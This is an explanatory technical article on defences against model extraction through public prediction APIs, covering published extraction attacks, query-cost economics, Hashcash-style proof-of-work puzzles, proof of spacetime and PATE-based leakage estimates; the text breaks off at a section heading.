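# Proof-of-work and other cost-imposing defences against model extraction through public APIs

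## Model extraction and the idea of charging for each answer

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model's behaviour when you can only send it inputs and read its outputs. The copier trains another model on those outputs. Researchers call the original the victim model and the copy the substitute model. Laboratories that build language models call extraction adversarial distillation when it is done without their permission. Any company that sells access to a model through a public API (an interface through which a customer's program sends requests and receives outputs) runs this risk, because customers can use the outputs as training data.

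Copying a model is attractive because it saves money. In a blog post, Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot cite a reported cost of more than $12 million for one training run of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. They explain that a copy can cost less because a trained model's predictions already carry information that its owner paid to draw out of the training data.

A cost-imposing defence keeps answering queries but increases the resources a copier needs to build a useful copy of the model. It can require computation, money or extra accounts, or limit the number of queries. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues proposed the most fully developed version, calibrated proof of work, in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022). A user's computer has to solve a puzzle before the user can read an answer, and the puzzles get harder for users whose queries reveal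 more about the model than normal. How well any such defence works depends on how many answers a copier needs, which varies by a factor of more than two thousand across the published attacks.

### From queries to a copy

Much of the research concerns image classifiers, models that sort a picture into one of a fixed set of classes. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 97 papers on stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of which attack image classifiers. The copier collects unlabelled pictures, sends them to the victim model one query at a time, and stores each picture with the answer it receives. The copier then trains a substitute on these pairs by ordinary supervised learning. Many attacks repeat these steps, using the partly trained substitute to help choose the next batch of pictures.

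How useful an answer is to the attacker depends on its form. The least informative answer is a label alone, which names the most likely class. The victim may also return a confidence score, the probabilities of all the classes, or even the logits, which are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) surveys earlier work and reports that every paper that compared labels with probabilities got better substitutes from probabilities.

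The loop is the same for a language model, except that the attacker sends prompts instead of pictures and receives written responses instead of labels. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares six such attacks under the same query budget. Two of them construct their own queries, while those that use a fixed pool of queries all draw from the same pool.

Copiers want different things from a copy. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separate theft, where the copier wants a working model without paying to develop it, from reconnaissance, where the copier wants a stand-in on which to prepare attacks against the victim. Two measures of success go with these motives. Write *f* for the victim and *f*′ for the substitute:

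- Task accuracy is the probability that *f*′(*x*) = *y*, where *x* is an input from the real task and *y* its correct label.
- Fidelity is the probability that *f*′(*x*) = *f*(*x*), where *x* comes from whatever set of inputs the copier cares about.

Task accuracy and fidelity conflict wherever the victim model errs. If it mistakes a cat for a dog, a copier seeking accuracy wants the substitute to answer "cat", while one seeking fidelity wants it to answer "dog". Fidelity matters most for reconnaissance, since an input that fools a close copy is likely to fool the original too.

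Fidelity is also harder to achieve than task accuracy. Jagielski and colleagues gave a simulated copier the victim's exact training set for a clothing-recognition task, and the two models still agreed on only about 93.4% of inputs. The random elements of training (starting values and the order of the examples) had led them to make different mistakes. Task accuracy isn't limited in this way, and the substitute can even be more accurate than the victim. Task accuracy is also the goal that threatens a provider's sales.

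### Six attacks and the data they need

Dziedzic and colleagues tested their defence against attacks that differ mainly in where the queries come from. Queries are in-distribution if they resemble the victim model's training data and out-of-distribution otherwise. The victim models in the table recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images).

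| Attack | Source of the queries | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Victim returns | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | In-distribution images | under 10,000 | under 10,000 | under 10,000 | Labels | Task accuracy |
| Active learning | In-distribution images | 1,000–10,000 | 1,000–25,000 | 1,000–9,000 | Labels | Task accuracy |
| Knockoff Nets | Real but unrelated images | 1,000–30,000 | 1,000–50,000 | 1,000–50,000 | Logits | Task accuracy |
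| CopyCat CNN | Real but unrelated images | 1,000–50,000 | 1,000–50,000 | 1,000–50,000 | Labels | Either |
| Jacobian | A few in-distribution images, then altered copies | 10,000–80,000 | 10,000–150,000 | 10,000–150,000 | Labels | Fidelity |
| DataFree | Synthetic images | 2 million | 2 million | 20 million | Logits | Task accuracy |

MixMatch needs so few answers from the victim because the copier also uses pictures it never submits as queries. It is a method of semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. For each unlabelled picture, the substitute makes predictions on several flipped or cropped versions, averages them, sharpens the average into a guessed label, and trains on that label. Jagielski and colleagues gave the copier the CIFAR-10 training images without their labels. With 250 queries, training only on the victim's answers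 reached an accuracy of 53.35%, while MixMatch reached 87.98%. With 4,000 queries, MixMatch reached 93.29%, compared with 95.75% for the victim.

In active learning, the copier also has a pool of suitable pictures, but chooses which to send based on the substitute trained so far. After each round, the copier sends the pictures for which the substitute's predictions are least certain, for instance those whose two most likely classes have almost equal probabilities. Dziedzic and colleagues ran a version that requested 1,000 answers per round and then retrained the substitute.

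With Knockoff Nets and CopyCat CNN, the copier doesn't need images suited to the victim model's task. They can send any available photographs, such as samples from ImageNet, a large public collection, and train on the victim's answers. Knockoff Nets can choose photographs at random or use earlier answers to learn which to send. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) explain that Knockoff Nets assumes a copier who knows nothing about the victim's design, training data or purpose, but can gather unlimited real-world data and send unlimited queries. Charging for each answer targets the assumption of unlimited queries.

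The Jacobian attack starts from a small set of images, 150 in the experiments of Dziedzic and colleagues. The copier trains a first substitute on them, changes each image slightly in the direction that would most alter the substitute's output, and queries the victim with the changed images. Repeated rounds trace the boundaries between the classes. The table gives fidelity as the goal because the attack's inventors wanted to find inputs that the victim would misclassify.

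DataFree, the attack Truong, Walls and colleagues described in *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), has the largest query counts. The copier starts with no images, so a second network, the generator, makes them from random noise. The generator is trained to produce images on which the substitute and the victim disagree, while the substitute is trained to match the victim's answers. Improving the generator requires knowing how the victim's output shifts as an image changes, which the interface doesn't show directly. The copier estimates this by sending slightly altered versions of an image and comparing the answers, which takes many queries. The method reached 0.99 of the victim's accuracy on SVHN with 2 million queries and 0.92 on CIFAR-10 with 20 million, which is 400 queries for every image in the CIFAR-10 training set.

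Experimenters chose these query counts, and an attack may need fewer. *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (2024) calls 20 million queries a common setting for CIFAR-10 and finds only small gains above 10 million. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber generated images with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and used at most 45,000 queries to train substitutes that scored between 74% and 79% on CIFAR-10. Those scores are well below DataFree's, but the attack used less than a four-hundredth of the queries. It is "data-free" in a loose sense, since Stable Diffusion itself learned from real photographs.

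### The copier's bill

A copier's total spending is

*N*(*p* + *w*) + *D* + *T*

where *N* is the number of queries, *p* the price of a query, *w* the cost of the work that the defence adds to each query, *D* the cost of the data to send, and *T* the cost of training the substitute. Write *B* for the cost of building an equivalent model or licensing one, whichever is less. Extraction makes no economic sense once the bill exceeds *B*, and so the added work deters a copier if

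*w* > (*B* − *D* − *T*)/*N* − *p*.

The fewer answers a copier needs, the larger the charge on each one has to be.

This condition is hard to apply because nobody has a reliable way to estimate *B*; Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues list the price of a model among the field's open questions. It also fits thieves who want the model for its own value better than attackers who want a stand-in to help them attack the original. Those attackers cannot license such a stand-in from a competitor, so the bill would have to exceed the value of the planned attack, which may be much more than the value of the model.

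In the example below, *w* is one second of computation for every query and every user, and an hour on one processor core is assumed to cost five cents, a round figure chosen to simplify the arithmetic. The query counts are ones at which Dziedzic and colleagues ran these attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Queries | Added computation | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 8,000 | 2 hours 13 minutes | $0.11 |
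| Knockoff Nets or CopyCat CNN | 30,000 | 8 hours 20 minutes | $0.42 |
| DataFree | 20 million | 231 days | $278 |

A flat charge falls almost entirely on copiers who lack good data. A copier with a stock of suitable pictures uses an afternoon of one processor's time and may not notice. The synthetic-image attack of Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, at 45,000 queries, would take twelve and a half hours, so a copier who accepts a weaker substitute can avoid the longest processing time in the table without collecting any photographs.

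The charge needed to deter a copier depends on how many queries the copier needs. Suppose that *B* exceeds *D* + *T* by $2,000 and that the provider charges nothing else for a query. The charge must then exceed $0.0001 per answer to deter a copier who needs 20 million queries, and $0.25 to deter one who needs 8,000. If computation costs five cents an hour, $0.0001 pays for about seven seconds of it, which a patient user might tolerate, but $0.25 pays for five hours, which no provider could ask of its customers. A uniform puzzle would therefore become unacceptable to customers long before it deterred a copier with good data.

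A uniform charge is also the same for copiers and customers. A business that sends 8,000 ordinary pictures faces the same charge as the MixMatch copier, and a very large customer faces the same charge as the DataFree copier. Dziedzic and colleagues considered using the number of queries alone to measure what a user has extracted, but rejected it as ineffective. They therefore vary the puzzle's difficulty with an estimate of how much each user's answers reveal.

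### How much the copier's own data decides

The value of an answer depends on the data the copier already has. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran et al., 2023) compared copiers who relied on their own data with copiers who added queries drawn from ImageNet. The added queries markedly improved results for copiers with little data of their own, especially on collections of indoor scenes and everyday objects, but helped less the more data a copier already had. Queries are therefore worth most to copiers with the worst data, who also have to send the most of them. A copier with plenty of suitable pictures uses the victim model to label them, which Jagielski and colleagues call using it as a "labeling oracle".

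Other experiments measure how the choice of pictures affects the substitute's accuracy. Truong and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 victim with 95.5% accuracy by sending it pictures from other datasets. Pictures from CIFAR-100, which is drawn from the same source, gave a substitute with 93.5% accuracy. House numbers gave 66.6% at best, and handwritten digits 37.2%. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber varied only the pictures, keeping the number of queries and the substitute's design fixed. At 45,000 queries, original CIFAR-10 images led to about 95% accuracy, images from a similar dataset to between 88% and 91%, and synthetic images to between 74% and 79%. With original images, 1,000 queries gave 82% or more, which is higher than synthetic images reached with 45,000.

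Without real data, the copier in that study also had no reliable way to check the result. The substitutes scored above 93% on held-out synthetic images, far better than on real ones, so a copier in that position may pay for a poor copy and believe it is good.

Easy tasks are an exception. When Truong and colleagues sent random inputs to the house-number classifier, they still got a substitute with more than 84% accuracy.

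How well pricing deters a copier depends on the data the copier already has. A copier with suitable pictures could build a model honestly by paying people to label them, at a total cost of *D* + *L* + *T*, where *L* is the cost of labelling. If *B* equals that sum, *D* and *T* drop out of the deterrence condition, leaving *N*(*p* + *w*) > *L*. The provider then has to charge more in total than human labellers would, over a small *N*, but it also has less to lose, since the copier saves only the cost of the labels. A copier without data also saves the cost of collecting it, which is often the greater part of a model's value, and needs enough queries for even a small charge to add up. Charging by the query therefore protects best where the provider's training data is rare and outsiders cannot approximate it. Language models take prompts as inputs, which anyone can write or collect, so their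 copiers are probably closer to the copier who already has data.

### Charging beside the older defences

Dziedzic and colleagues sort earlier defences into three types. One type, active defences, alters the outputs so that a substitute model trained on them performs worse. The provider may keep the top class but distort the probabilities, or send wrong answers to queries that look out-of-distribution. Honest users get the distorted outputs too, and a copier can try to clean them up. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* tests this by having the copier paraphrase or back-translate a language model's protected responses before training on them.

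Passive defences either truncate the outputs, for example to a bare label, or monitor queries for signs of an attack. Truncation gives every user less information. Detection does not change the answers, but the provider has to keep records on each user and guess correctly what an attack looks like. PRADA, a detector from 2019, assumes that the distances between an honest user's queries follow a normal distribution and that the distances between an attacker's mixed natural and synthetic queries do not. It does not generalise to attacks that send only natural images, such as Knockoff Nets.

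Reactive defences help the owner detect or prove theft after it has happened. In watermarking, the owner plants a secret pattern that will show up in a copy. Dataset inference tests whether a suspect model reflects knowledge of the owner's private training data, and proof of learning documents the training step by step to support a claim of ownership. All three require at least partial access to the suspect model, which the owner doesn't get if the copier keeps the substitute private or uses it only to prepare attacks.

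Calibrated proof of work belongs to a fourth class, which Dziedzic and colleagues call pro-active. The provider leaves the answers and the model unchanged and keeps one number per user, a running estimate of leakage. The drawback is that customers must solve a computational puzzle before they can read the answers. Dziedzic and colleagues aimed to at most double an honest user's total time, and they concede that even this is "not prohibitive but also non-negligible". In their blog post, they suggest that a provider could instead make users wait for a certified length of time, which would waste less energy, or charge more money for queries that reveal more.

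## How a computational puzzle puts a price on a query

Requiring computation in exchange for access began as a remedy for junk mail. *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed that senders compute a moderately hard function of each message before the recipient's mail program would accept it. A few seconds of computation hardly matters to someone sending one letter, but it adds up for someone mailing a million strangers. Dwork and Naor avoided charging money because they didn't want a note between friends to cost as much as a stamp.

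They called such a function a pricing function and set three conditions for it:

- Computing it takes moderate effort.
- Computing it for many messages takes about as much effort per message as computing it for one.
- Checking a result is easy.

The second condition matters most against model extraction, because copying a model takes many queries. Dwork and Naor describe a puzzle that fails this condition, in which the sender must find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. After some preparation, a bulk mailer can solve many of these puzzles with far less computation per puzzle than an ordinary sender needs to solve one.

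Adam Back proposed Hashcash in 1997 without knowing of this work. *Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes a puzzle that uses a hash function, which turns any string into a fixed-length string of bits that looks random. The sender combines the recipient's address with random text, changing the text until the hash of the whole begins with a required number of zeros. If the hash function is good, nobody knows a faster way to find such a hash than to try one input after another.

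In *Proofs of Work and Bread Pudding Protocols* (1999), Jakobsson and Juels defined a proof of work as a demonstration that someone has done a certain amount of computation within a specified interval of time. The interval matters because Dwork and Naor's puzzle depended only on things a spammer could know in advance, so the spammer could prepare proofs for a large batch of mail and then send it all at once. Back describes the same weakness in Hashcash, where an attacker might spend a year computing tokens that are all valid on one day.

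A server can prevent this by issuing a fresh challenge for each request, which e-mail doesn't allow. Juels and Brainard (1999), in *Client Puzzles*, used such challenges against denial-of-service attacks that exhaust a server by requesting more connections than it can hold. They compare the server to a restaurant with 40 tables that takes bookings up to a day ahead and requires an hour-long puzzle for each one. A diner has to solve only one puzzle, while a saboteur with one computer can solve only 24 in a day, too few to fill the restaurant. They propose sending puzzles only during an attack and making them harder as it worsens. Nygren, Erb and colleagues (2016), in *TLS Client Puzzles Extension*, drafted a version for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections.

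### From query to answer

Dziedzic and colleagues apply the client puzzle to a prediction service. The exchange runs as follows:

1. The user sends a query.
2. The provider estimates how much the answer would reveal, adds this to the user's running total, and uses the total to set the difficulty *k*.
3. The provider sends the user a challenge string and the value of *k*.
4. The user's software adds a suffix to the challenge, hashes the result, and tries new suffixes until a hash begins with *k* zero bits.
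5. The software returns the successful suffix. The provider hashes the challenge and suffix once and counts the zeros.
6. If the solution is correct, the victim model computes the answer and the provider releases it.

The provider has to issue the challenge because *k* depends on the user's history. In the original Hashcash, the client picks its own starting string, so the provider would have no opportunity to demand more work from a particular user. An API already has a two-way channel for this exchange. Juels and Brainard noted the drawback of needing special software, such as a browser plug-in, but API customers already run a program that could include the solver.

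The provider has to estimate the leakage in step 2 before the user has done any work, so someone who sends queries and ignores the puzzles still uses some of the provider's computing time.

### How long a puzzle takes

Each suffix has the same chance of success, *p* = 2^(−*k*), because each of the first *k* bits is zero half the time. The probability that the first success comes on try *j* is

(1 − *p*)^(*j* − 1) × *p*

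The number of tries follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/*p* = 2^*k*, so each further zero bit doubles the expected work. The variance is 2^*k*(2^*k* − 1), which makes the standard deviation almost exactly as large as the mean, and no one can reliably predict a single wait. The search is also memoryless, so a user who has tried for a minute without success has the same expected remaining wait as one who has just begun.

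The chance that a search is still running after *j* tries is (1 − *p*)^*j*, or about e^(−*j*/2^*k*). The table applies this to a computer that tries one million hashes per second.

| Zero bits | Mean wait | 5% of searches finish within | Half finish within | 5% are still running after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 s | 0.05 s | 0.7 s | 3.1 s |
| 22 | 4.2 s | 0.2 s | 2.9 s | 12.6 s |
| 24 | 16.8 s | 0.9 s | 11.6 s | 50 s |
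| 28 | 268 s | 14 s | 186 s | 804 s |

This variation in solving time hardly affects a copier, because fast and slow solutions average out. Over 8,000 puzzles of equal difficulty, the standard deviation of the total time is about 1% of its mean. A customer with one urgent query faces the full uncertainty about how long the puzzle will take.

Back credits Juels and Brainard with the remedy of replacing one puzzle with several easier ones. Sixteen puzzles of *k* − 4 bits take 2^*k* tries on average, the same as one puzzle of *k* bits, but the standard deviation falls to a quarter of the mean, and 90% of waits last between 0.63 and 1.44 times the mean. The provider has to check sixteen hashes instead of one, which is still very little work.

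The original Hashcash program counted zeros in hexadecimal notation, where each digit represents four bits, so each extra zero multiplied the work by sixteen. Dziedzic and colleagues report that five hexadecimal zeros usually took less than a second, six could take 20 seconds or more, and seven took up to 511 seconds. These times fit a machine that tries roughly a million hashes per second, which would average 1, 17 and 268 seconds. A 511-second search for seven zeros is only moderately unlucky, since about one in seven would take longer.

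With such large steps, a provider that wanted an average wait of four seconds would have to choose between one second and seventeen. Dziedzic and colleagues therefore rewrote the program to count binary zeros, and requiring 22 of them gives the four-second wait.

To turn difficulty into money, write *r* for the number of hashes a machine tries per second and *c* for the cost of running it for a second. The work added to each query then costs, on average,

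*w* = *c* × 2^*k* / *r*

If a computer tries a million hashes per second and costs five cents an hour to run, a puzzle needs about 23 zero bits to impose the earlier example's charge of $0.0001 per answer on a copier who needs 20 million answers. It needs about 34 zero bits to impose the charge of $0.25 per answer on a copier who needs 8,000.

Dwork, Goldberg and Naor (2003) made the same kind of calculation for spam in *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*. They estimated that a machine that had been sending hundreds of thousands of messages a day could send only eight thousand if each message took ten seconds. Whether that would have stopped spam is disputed. Eight thousand answers were enough for the MixMatch extraction attack on CIFAR-10, so the same ten seconds per query would delay the attacker by about a day.

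### The properties this defence needs

Back classified puzzles by six properties, and Dziedzic and colleagues went through the list to decide which ones a prediction service needs.

| Property | What it means | Does the defence need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Easy checking | The server can verify a solution at little cost | Yes, at least cheaply enough to be practical |
| Predictable cost | The work is fixed, or random with an upper limit, or random without one | No, though a fixed cost is best |
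| Interaction | The server issues the challenge | Yes |
| Public audit | Anyone can check a solution without secret information | No |
| No trapdoor | The server has no secret shortcut to a solution | No, but desirable |
| Resistance to parallel solving | Several processors cannot share one puzzle | No |

Hashcash with a server-issued challenge meets both requirements. The number of tries it takes is random and has no upper limit, as the waiting times show. Juels and Brainard's puzzle does have a limit. The server takes a string it knows, hides *k* of its bits, and sends the rest along with the string's hash, so the client needs at most 2^*k* tries to recover the missing bits. Back argues that this limit makes little practical difference to how long people wait.

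Public audit matters if the provider has a reason to exaggerate its traffic, as a website does when advertisers pay per visit. A model provider whose users pay it directly has no such reason, though an audit could still confirm how many queries it answered. A trapdoor creates a secret that someone could steal, and the provider would have to replace its keys periodically. Dwork and Naor wanted this shortcut so that an authority could sell cheap bulk mailings, for example to conference organisers. A model provider does not need one, because it can send a trusted customer an easier puzzle.

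Hashcash can be solved in parallel. The tries are independent, so sixteen processors searching different suffixes will finish in about a sixteenth of the time. Dziedzic and colleagues describe it as difficult to parallelise, which seems to be a mistake. One alternative is the time-lock puzzle, which requires a long chain of calculations that each depend on the one before. Back thought such puzzles offered little extra protection, because an attacker with many machines can give each machine its own puzzle instead of splitting one up.

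Back allowed an exception for servers that limit how many challenges they give to "a recognizably unique client". A model API with named accounts can be such a server. If it issued each account one puzzle at a time, a puzzle that could not be split across processors would limit how fast each account could collect answers. To collect them faster, the copier would need more accounts, and Back warns that a single client can easily pose as several.

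### Fast and slow machines

The difficulty determines the expected number of tries, but the time they take depends on the user's hardware. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues measured how much this time varied across five machines that people used for e-mail at the time in *Moderately Hard, Memory-bound Functions* (2003). Each machine produced 100 Hashcash tokens of 20 bits, which takes about 105 million tries on average. Each also solved a set of memory-bound puzzles, whose speed depends mainly on how quickly a machine can read from memory. The hash rates in the table were calculated from the token times.

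| Machine | Price | Time for 100 tokens | Hashes per second | Time for memory-bound puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | $3,000 | 110 s | 950,000 | 24 s |
| Desktop | $600 | 140 s | 750,000 | 22 s |
| Laptop | $1,000 | 330 s | 320,000 | 42 s |
| Set-top box | $300 | 1,430 s | 73,000 | 91 s |
| Handheld organiser | $500 | 1,920 s | 55,000 | 100 s |

The server computed Hashcash 17.5 times as fast as the handheld organiser, so a puzzle that took the server ten seconds would have taken the organiser almost three minutes. These measurements are more than twenty years old, and the ratio between a current phone and a current server may be quite different.

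Graphics processors and specialised chips should widen the gap, since they can run many independent tries at once. Bitcoin uses a form of Hashcash, and its miners rely on chips that only compute hashes. Each doubling of speed cancels one zero bit of difficulty, so hardware a thousand times as fast as a customer's cancels about ten. The provider cannot restore those ten bits without making the customer wait a thousand times as long. This is a particular problem for defences against extraction, because copiers often already have graphics processors for training the substitute.

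A copier can also use faster software to solve the same puzzle in less computing time. Dziedzic and colleagues wrote their solver in Python, which is slow for this kind of work, and the provider cannot make users run that version.

Memory-bound puzzles are the best-developed way to reduce the hardware gap. Processor speeds vary widely between machines, but main-memory read times vary much less. Among the machines Abadi and colleagues tested, clock speeds varied by a factor of 12 and memory read times by a factor of 4.2.

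Their puzzle uses a function *F* that is easy to compute forwards and hard to reverse. The server picks a secret number and applies *F* repeatedly, mixing in the step number each time. It sends the client the final result and a checksum of the sequence of values leading to it. The client has to work backwards to the secret. The quickest way is to build a table that reverses *F* and look up one value after another. The table is too large for the processor's cache, the small, fast memory on the chip, so most lookups go to main memory, which is slower.

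Several inputs can lead to the same output, so the client has to search a tree of possible paths. The tree's size grows with the square of the number of steps. With 2,048 steps, the server applies *F* 2,048 times, while the client needs about a million memory reads.

The slowest machine took 4.5 times as long as the fastest on these puzzles. Dwork, Goldberg and Naor then found that a client can store a compact summary in its cache and reverse *F* with about four forward computations, without touching main memory. As processors become faster, this method becomes quicker than the table lookups, and the time needed to solve the puzzle again depends on processor speed.

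One proposed puzzle sends the client on random walks through a large fixed table of random numbers. The paper that introduced it proves a lower bound, in an idealised model, on the number of memory reads needed to solve it. In the paper's tests, a set-top box with a 233 MHz processor was only about four times slower than a 3.06 GHz workstation.

Dwork and colleagues accept that a processor with a huge, fast cache might defeat the scheme, though someone would have to pay to design and build it. Stewart (2003), in *Microsoft publicly announces Penny Black PoW postage project*, quotes a message in which Back reads their conclusion as suggesting that memory-bound puzzles could be even more vulnerable to special hardware than ordinary puzzles. Dziedzic and colleagues mention the advantage of faster chips but still use Hashcash.

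### Charging time or storage instead

Solving a Hashcash puzzle produces nothing of value except the proof. Jakobsson and Juels suggested puzzles whose results the verifier could reuse, and showed how to use them to produce a kind of digital coin. Dziedzic and colleagues suggested proof of elapsed time as a less wasteful alternative. The user's processor must stay reserved for a set period without calculating anything, and then certifies that the period has passed.

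The certificate is only as trustworthy as the hardware that issues it, so proof of elapsed time depends on secure instructions built into certain processors. A user without such a processor could rent a suitable machine from a cloud provider. The API provider could impose a delay more simply by holding back the answer and checking its own clock, but the certificate also makes each wait occupy a processor. This prevents a copier from waiting for thousands of answers at once on one cheap machine. A faster processor does not shorten the wait, though a copier can still run more waits at once by using more machines.

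Fukuda (2023), in *Proof of Spacetime as a Defensive Technique Against Model Extraction Attacks*, built and tested a scheme that requires users to keep data in storage over time. The user first solves a Hashcash puzzle and fills some storage with hashed values. The user then hashes these values in pairs, then the results in pairs, until a single hash represents them all. The provider uses the values and the tree of hashes to check that the user has the data. The storage requirement is the same for everyone, but the required time grows with the gap between the user's measured leakage and that of a normal user.

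Fukuda compared the scheme with proof of work on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.6% accuracy. A simulated honest user and two attackers each sent 5,000 queries from an ordinary desktop computer.

| User | Time, proof of work | Time, proof of spacetime | Electricity, proof of work | Electricity, proof of spacetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 13.3 hours | 8.5 hours | 2.40 kWh | 1.75 kWh |
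| Knockoff Nets | 83.2 hours | 100.3 hours | 9.36 kWh | 8.44 kWh |
| CopyCat CNN | 103.9 hours | 99.6 hours | 11.52 kWh | 8.13 kWh |

Fukuda concludes that proof of spacetime takes attackers 1.07 times as long as proof of work on average and uses 0.79 times the electricity. The time varied by attack, with Knockoff Nets taking 20% longer and CopyCat CNN 4% less. With one result for each combination, it is hard to say whether the scheme slows attackers more than proof of work does. The reduction in electricity is more consistent, but it also makes extraction cheaper. At Fukuda's price of 31 yen per kilowatt-hour, CopyCat's electricity bill falls from about 357 yen to 252.

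Honest users waited a long time under both versions, averaging 9.6 seconds per picture with proof of work and 6.1 seconds with proof of spacetime. An undefended CIFAR-10 classifier took less than 0.02 seconds per picture in experiments by Dziedzic and colleagues. Fukuda did not report how accurate the attackers' substitute models were, so the results compare the burdens of the defences but don't show how good a copy the attackers obtained.

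Fukuda expects the storage requirement to stop copiers from using several accounts at once, but did not test this, and the paper's own prices make it doubtful. In the paper, holding one megabyte for one second costs 2.5 × 10^(−10) yen. Holding a gigabyte for the whole 100-hour Knockoff attack would therefore cost about 0.09 yen, and doing so for each of a hundred accounts would cost about 9 yen.

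## Measuring how much an answer gives away

To burden copiers more than customers, a provider has to estimate how much each user gains from the answers. The number of queries, the obvious measure, doesn't separate the two groups. Dziedzic and colleagues compared an ordinary user, who sends pictures resembling the training data, with a Knockoff Nets attacker, who sends unrelated ones. After 10,000 queries to a handwritten-digit classifier, a substitute trained on the ordinary user's answers reached 98.4% accuracy, and one trained on the attacker's answers reached 98.7%. After 9,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier, the figures were 65.7% and 64.0%.

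Dziedzic and colleagues therefore base the amount of work a user must do on privacy cost, an estimate of how much the answers reveal about the victim model's training data. On the handwritten digits, the attacker's privacy cost was about twice the ordinary user's.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one record from a computation on many records. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' files, then trains another with one file left out. If an observer cannot tell which model is which, their outputs reveal almost nothing about that patient. The computation has to include some randomness, so the definition compares the probabilities of its possible outputs with and without the record.

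Let *M* be the randomised procedure, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one record. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

The number ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. The probability can change by a factor of at most about 1.11 when ε = 0.1, 2.7 when ε = 1, and 22,000 when ε = 10, which is hardly a limit. The number δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails.

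Deep learning has two standard ways to achieve differential privacy. DP-SGD adds noise to the model's updates during training. Queries to the trained model don't add to its privacy loss, so that loss can't be used to compare how much different queries reveal. PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, adds noise to the answers instead. Each answer therefore has its own privacy loss, which a provider can use to decide how large a burden to impose on that query.

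### Turning votes into a cost

Calibrated proof of work uses the version of PATE that Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, developed for training models on sensitive data. The provider adapts it as follows:

1. Before opening the service, the provider splits the training data into separate parts and trains a model, called a teacher, on each part. Dziedzic and colleagues used 250 teachers for MNIST and SVHN and 50 for CIFAR-10.
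2. When a query arrives, each teacher votes for a class.
3. The provider calculates the privacy cost from how strongly the teachers agree and adds it to the user's running total. The answer itself still comes from the original model.

Agreement among the teachers matters because each training record belongs to only one teacher's part of the data, so removing a record can change only one vote. One vote makes no difference to the result when the teachers vote 240 to 10, but it could when they vote 130 to 120 and noise is added to the counts.

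In ordinary PATE, the provider adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each class's vote count and returns the class with the highest noisy count. Let *q* be the probability that the noise makes some class other than the teachers' first choice win. Papernot and colleagues show that

*q* ≤ ½ Σ erfc((*n*_top − *n*_i) / 2σ)

where *n*_top is the number of votes for the leading class, *n*_i is the number for a rival class *i*, and the sum runs over all the rivals. The complementary error function, erfc, equals 1 at zero and falls very quickly as its argument grows. Each term is the probability that noise wipes out the leader's advantage over one rival. With two classes, the formula gives *q* exactly. With more, it overestimates *q*, because it counts outcomes in which several rivals overtake the leader more than once. A ten-way tie would give 4.5, which isn't a possible probability.

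The table works through some votes with 250 teachers, two classes and σ = 10, the noise setting used for MNIST and SVHN.

| Votes | Lead divided by 2σ | *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 240 to 10 | 11.5 | about 10^(−59) |
| 150 to 100 | 2.5 | 0.0002 |
| 140 to 110 | 1.5 | 0.017 |
| 130 to 120 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

Papernot and colleagues prove a further bound that converts *q* into a privacy loss, which approaches zero as *q* does. When the vote is close, this bound is too loose to help, so they use a fixed maximum that depends on the noise but not on the votes.

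### Adding up the queries

A running total needs a rule for combining costs. PATE uses Rényi differential privacy, which measures how far apart two output distributions *P* and *Q* are by

*D*_λ(*P*‖*Q*) = 1/(λ − 1) × log E[(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))^λ]

where the average is over outputs *x* drawn from *Q*. The order λ, a number above 1, determines how much weight the largest differences receive. For a fixed order, the cost of a series of queries is at most the sum of their separate costs, even if the user chooses each query after seeing earlier answers. The maximum for one query is λ/σ², so *m* queries cost at most *m*λ/σ², as *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles* (2021) sets out.

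To turn the sum into an ordinary ε, the provider adds log(1/δ)/(λ − 1) once for the whole series and chooses the order λ that gives the smallest result. In one experiment by Papernot and colleagues, a standard rule that ignored the votes would have given ε = 10.14, while their analysis gave 0.837.

The PATE totals that Dziedzic and colleagues published do not seem to follow this procedure. With σ = 10 and δ = 10^(−5), the value Papernot and colleagues used for MNIST, the total for 10,000 queries cannot exceed about 168, however the teachers vote. The published totals are 2,576 for the ordinary user and 5,301 for the Knockoff attacker. They fit a simpler calculation, which converts each query's privacy loss to ε separately and then adds up the results. It gives at most about 0.69 per query. The DataFree attack, whose synthetic images should divide the teachers most, averaged 0.695, almost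 exactly that maximum.

This matters even if the provider only wants to compare users, because adding the conversion term for every query shrinks the relative differences between users. A unanimous vote on MNIST would score about 0.19 instead of almost zero, so the highest-scoring query would score less than four times as much as the lowest.

### A measure without a guarantee

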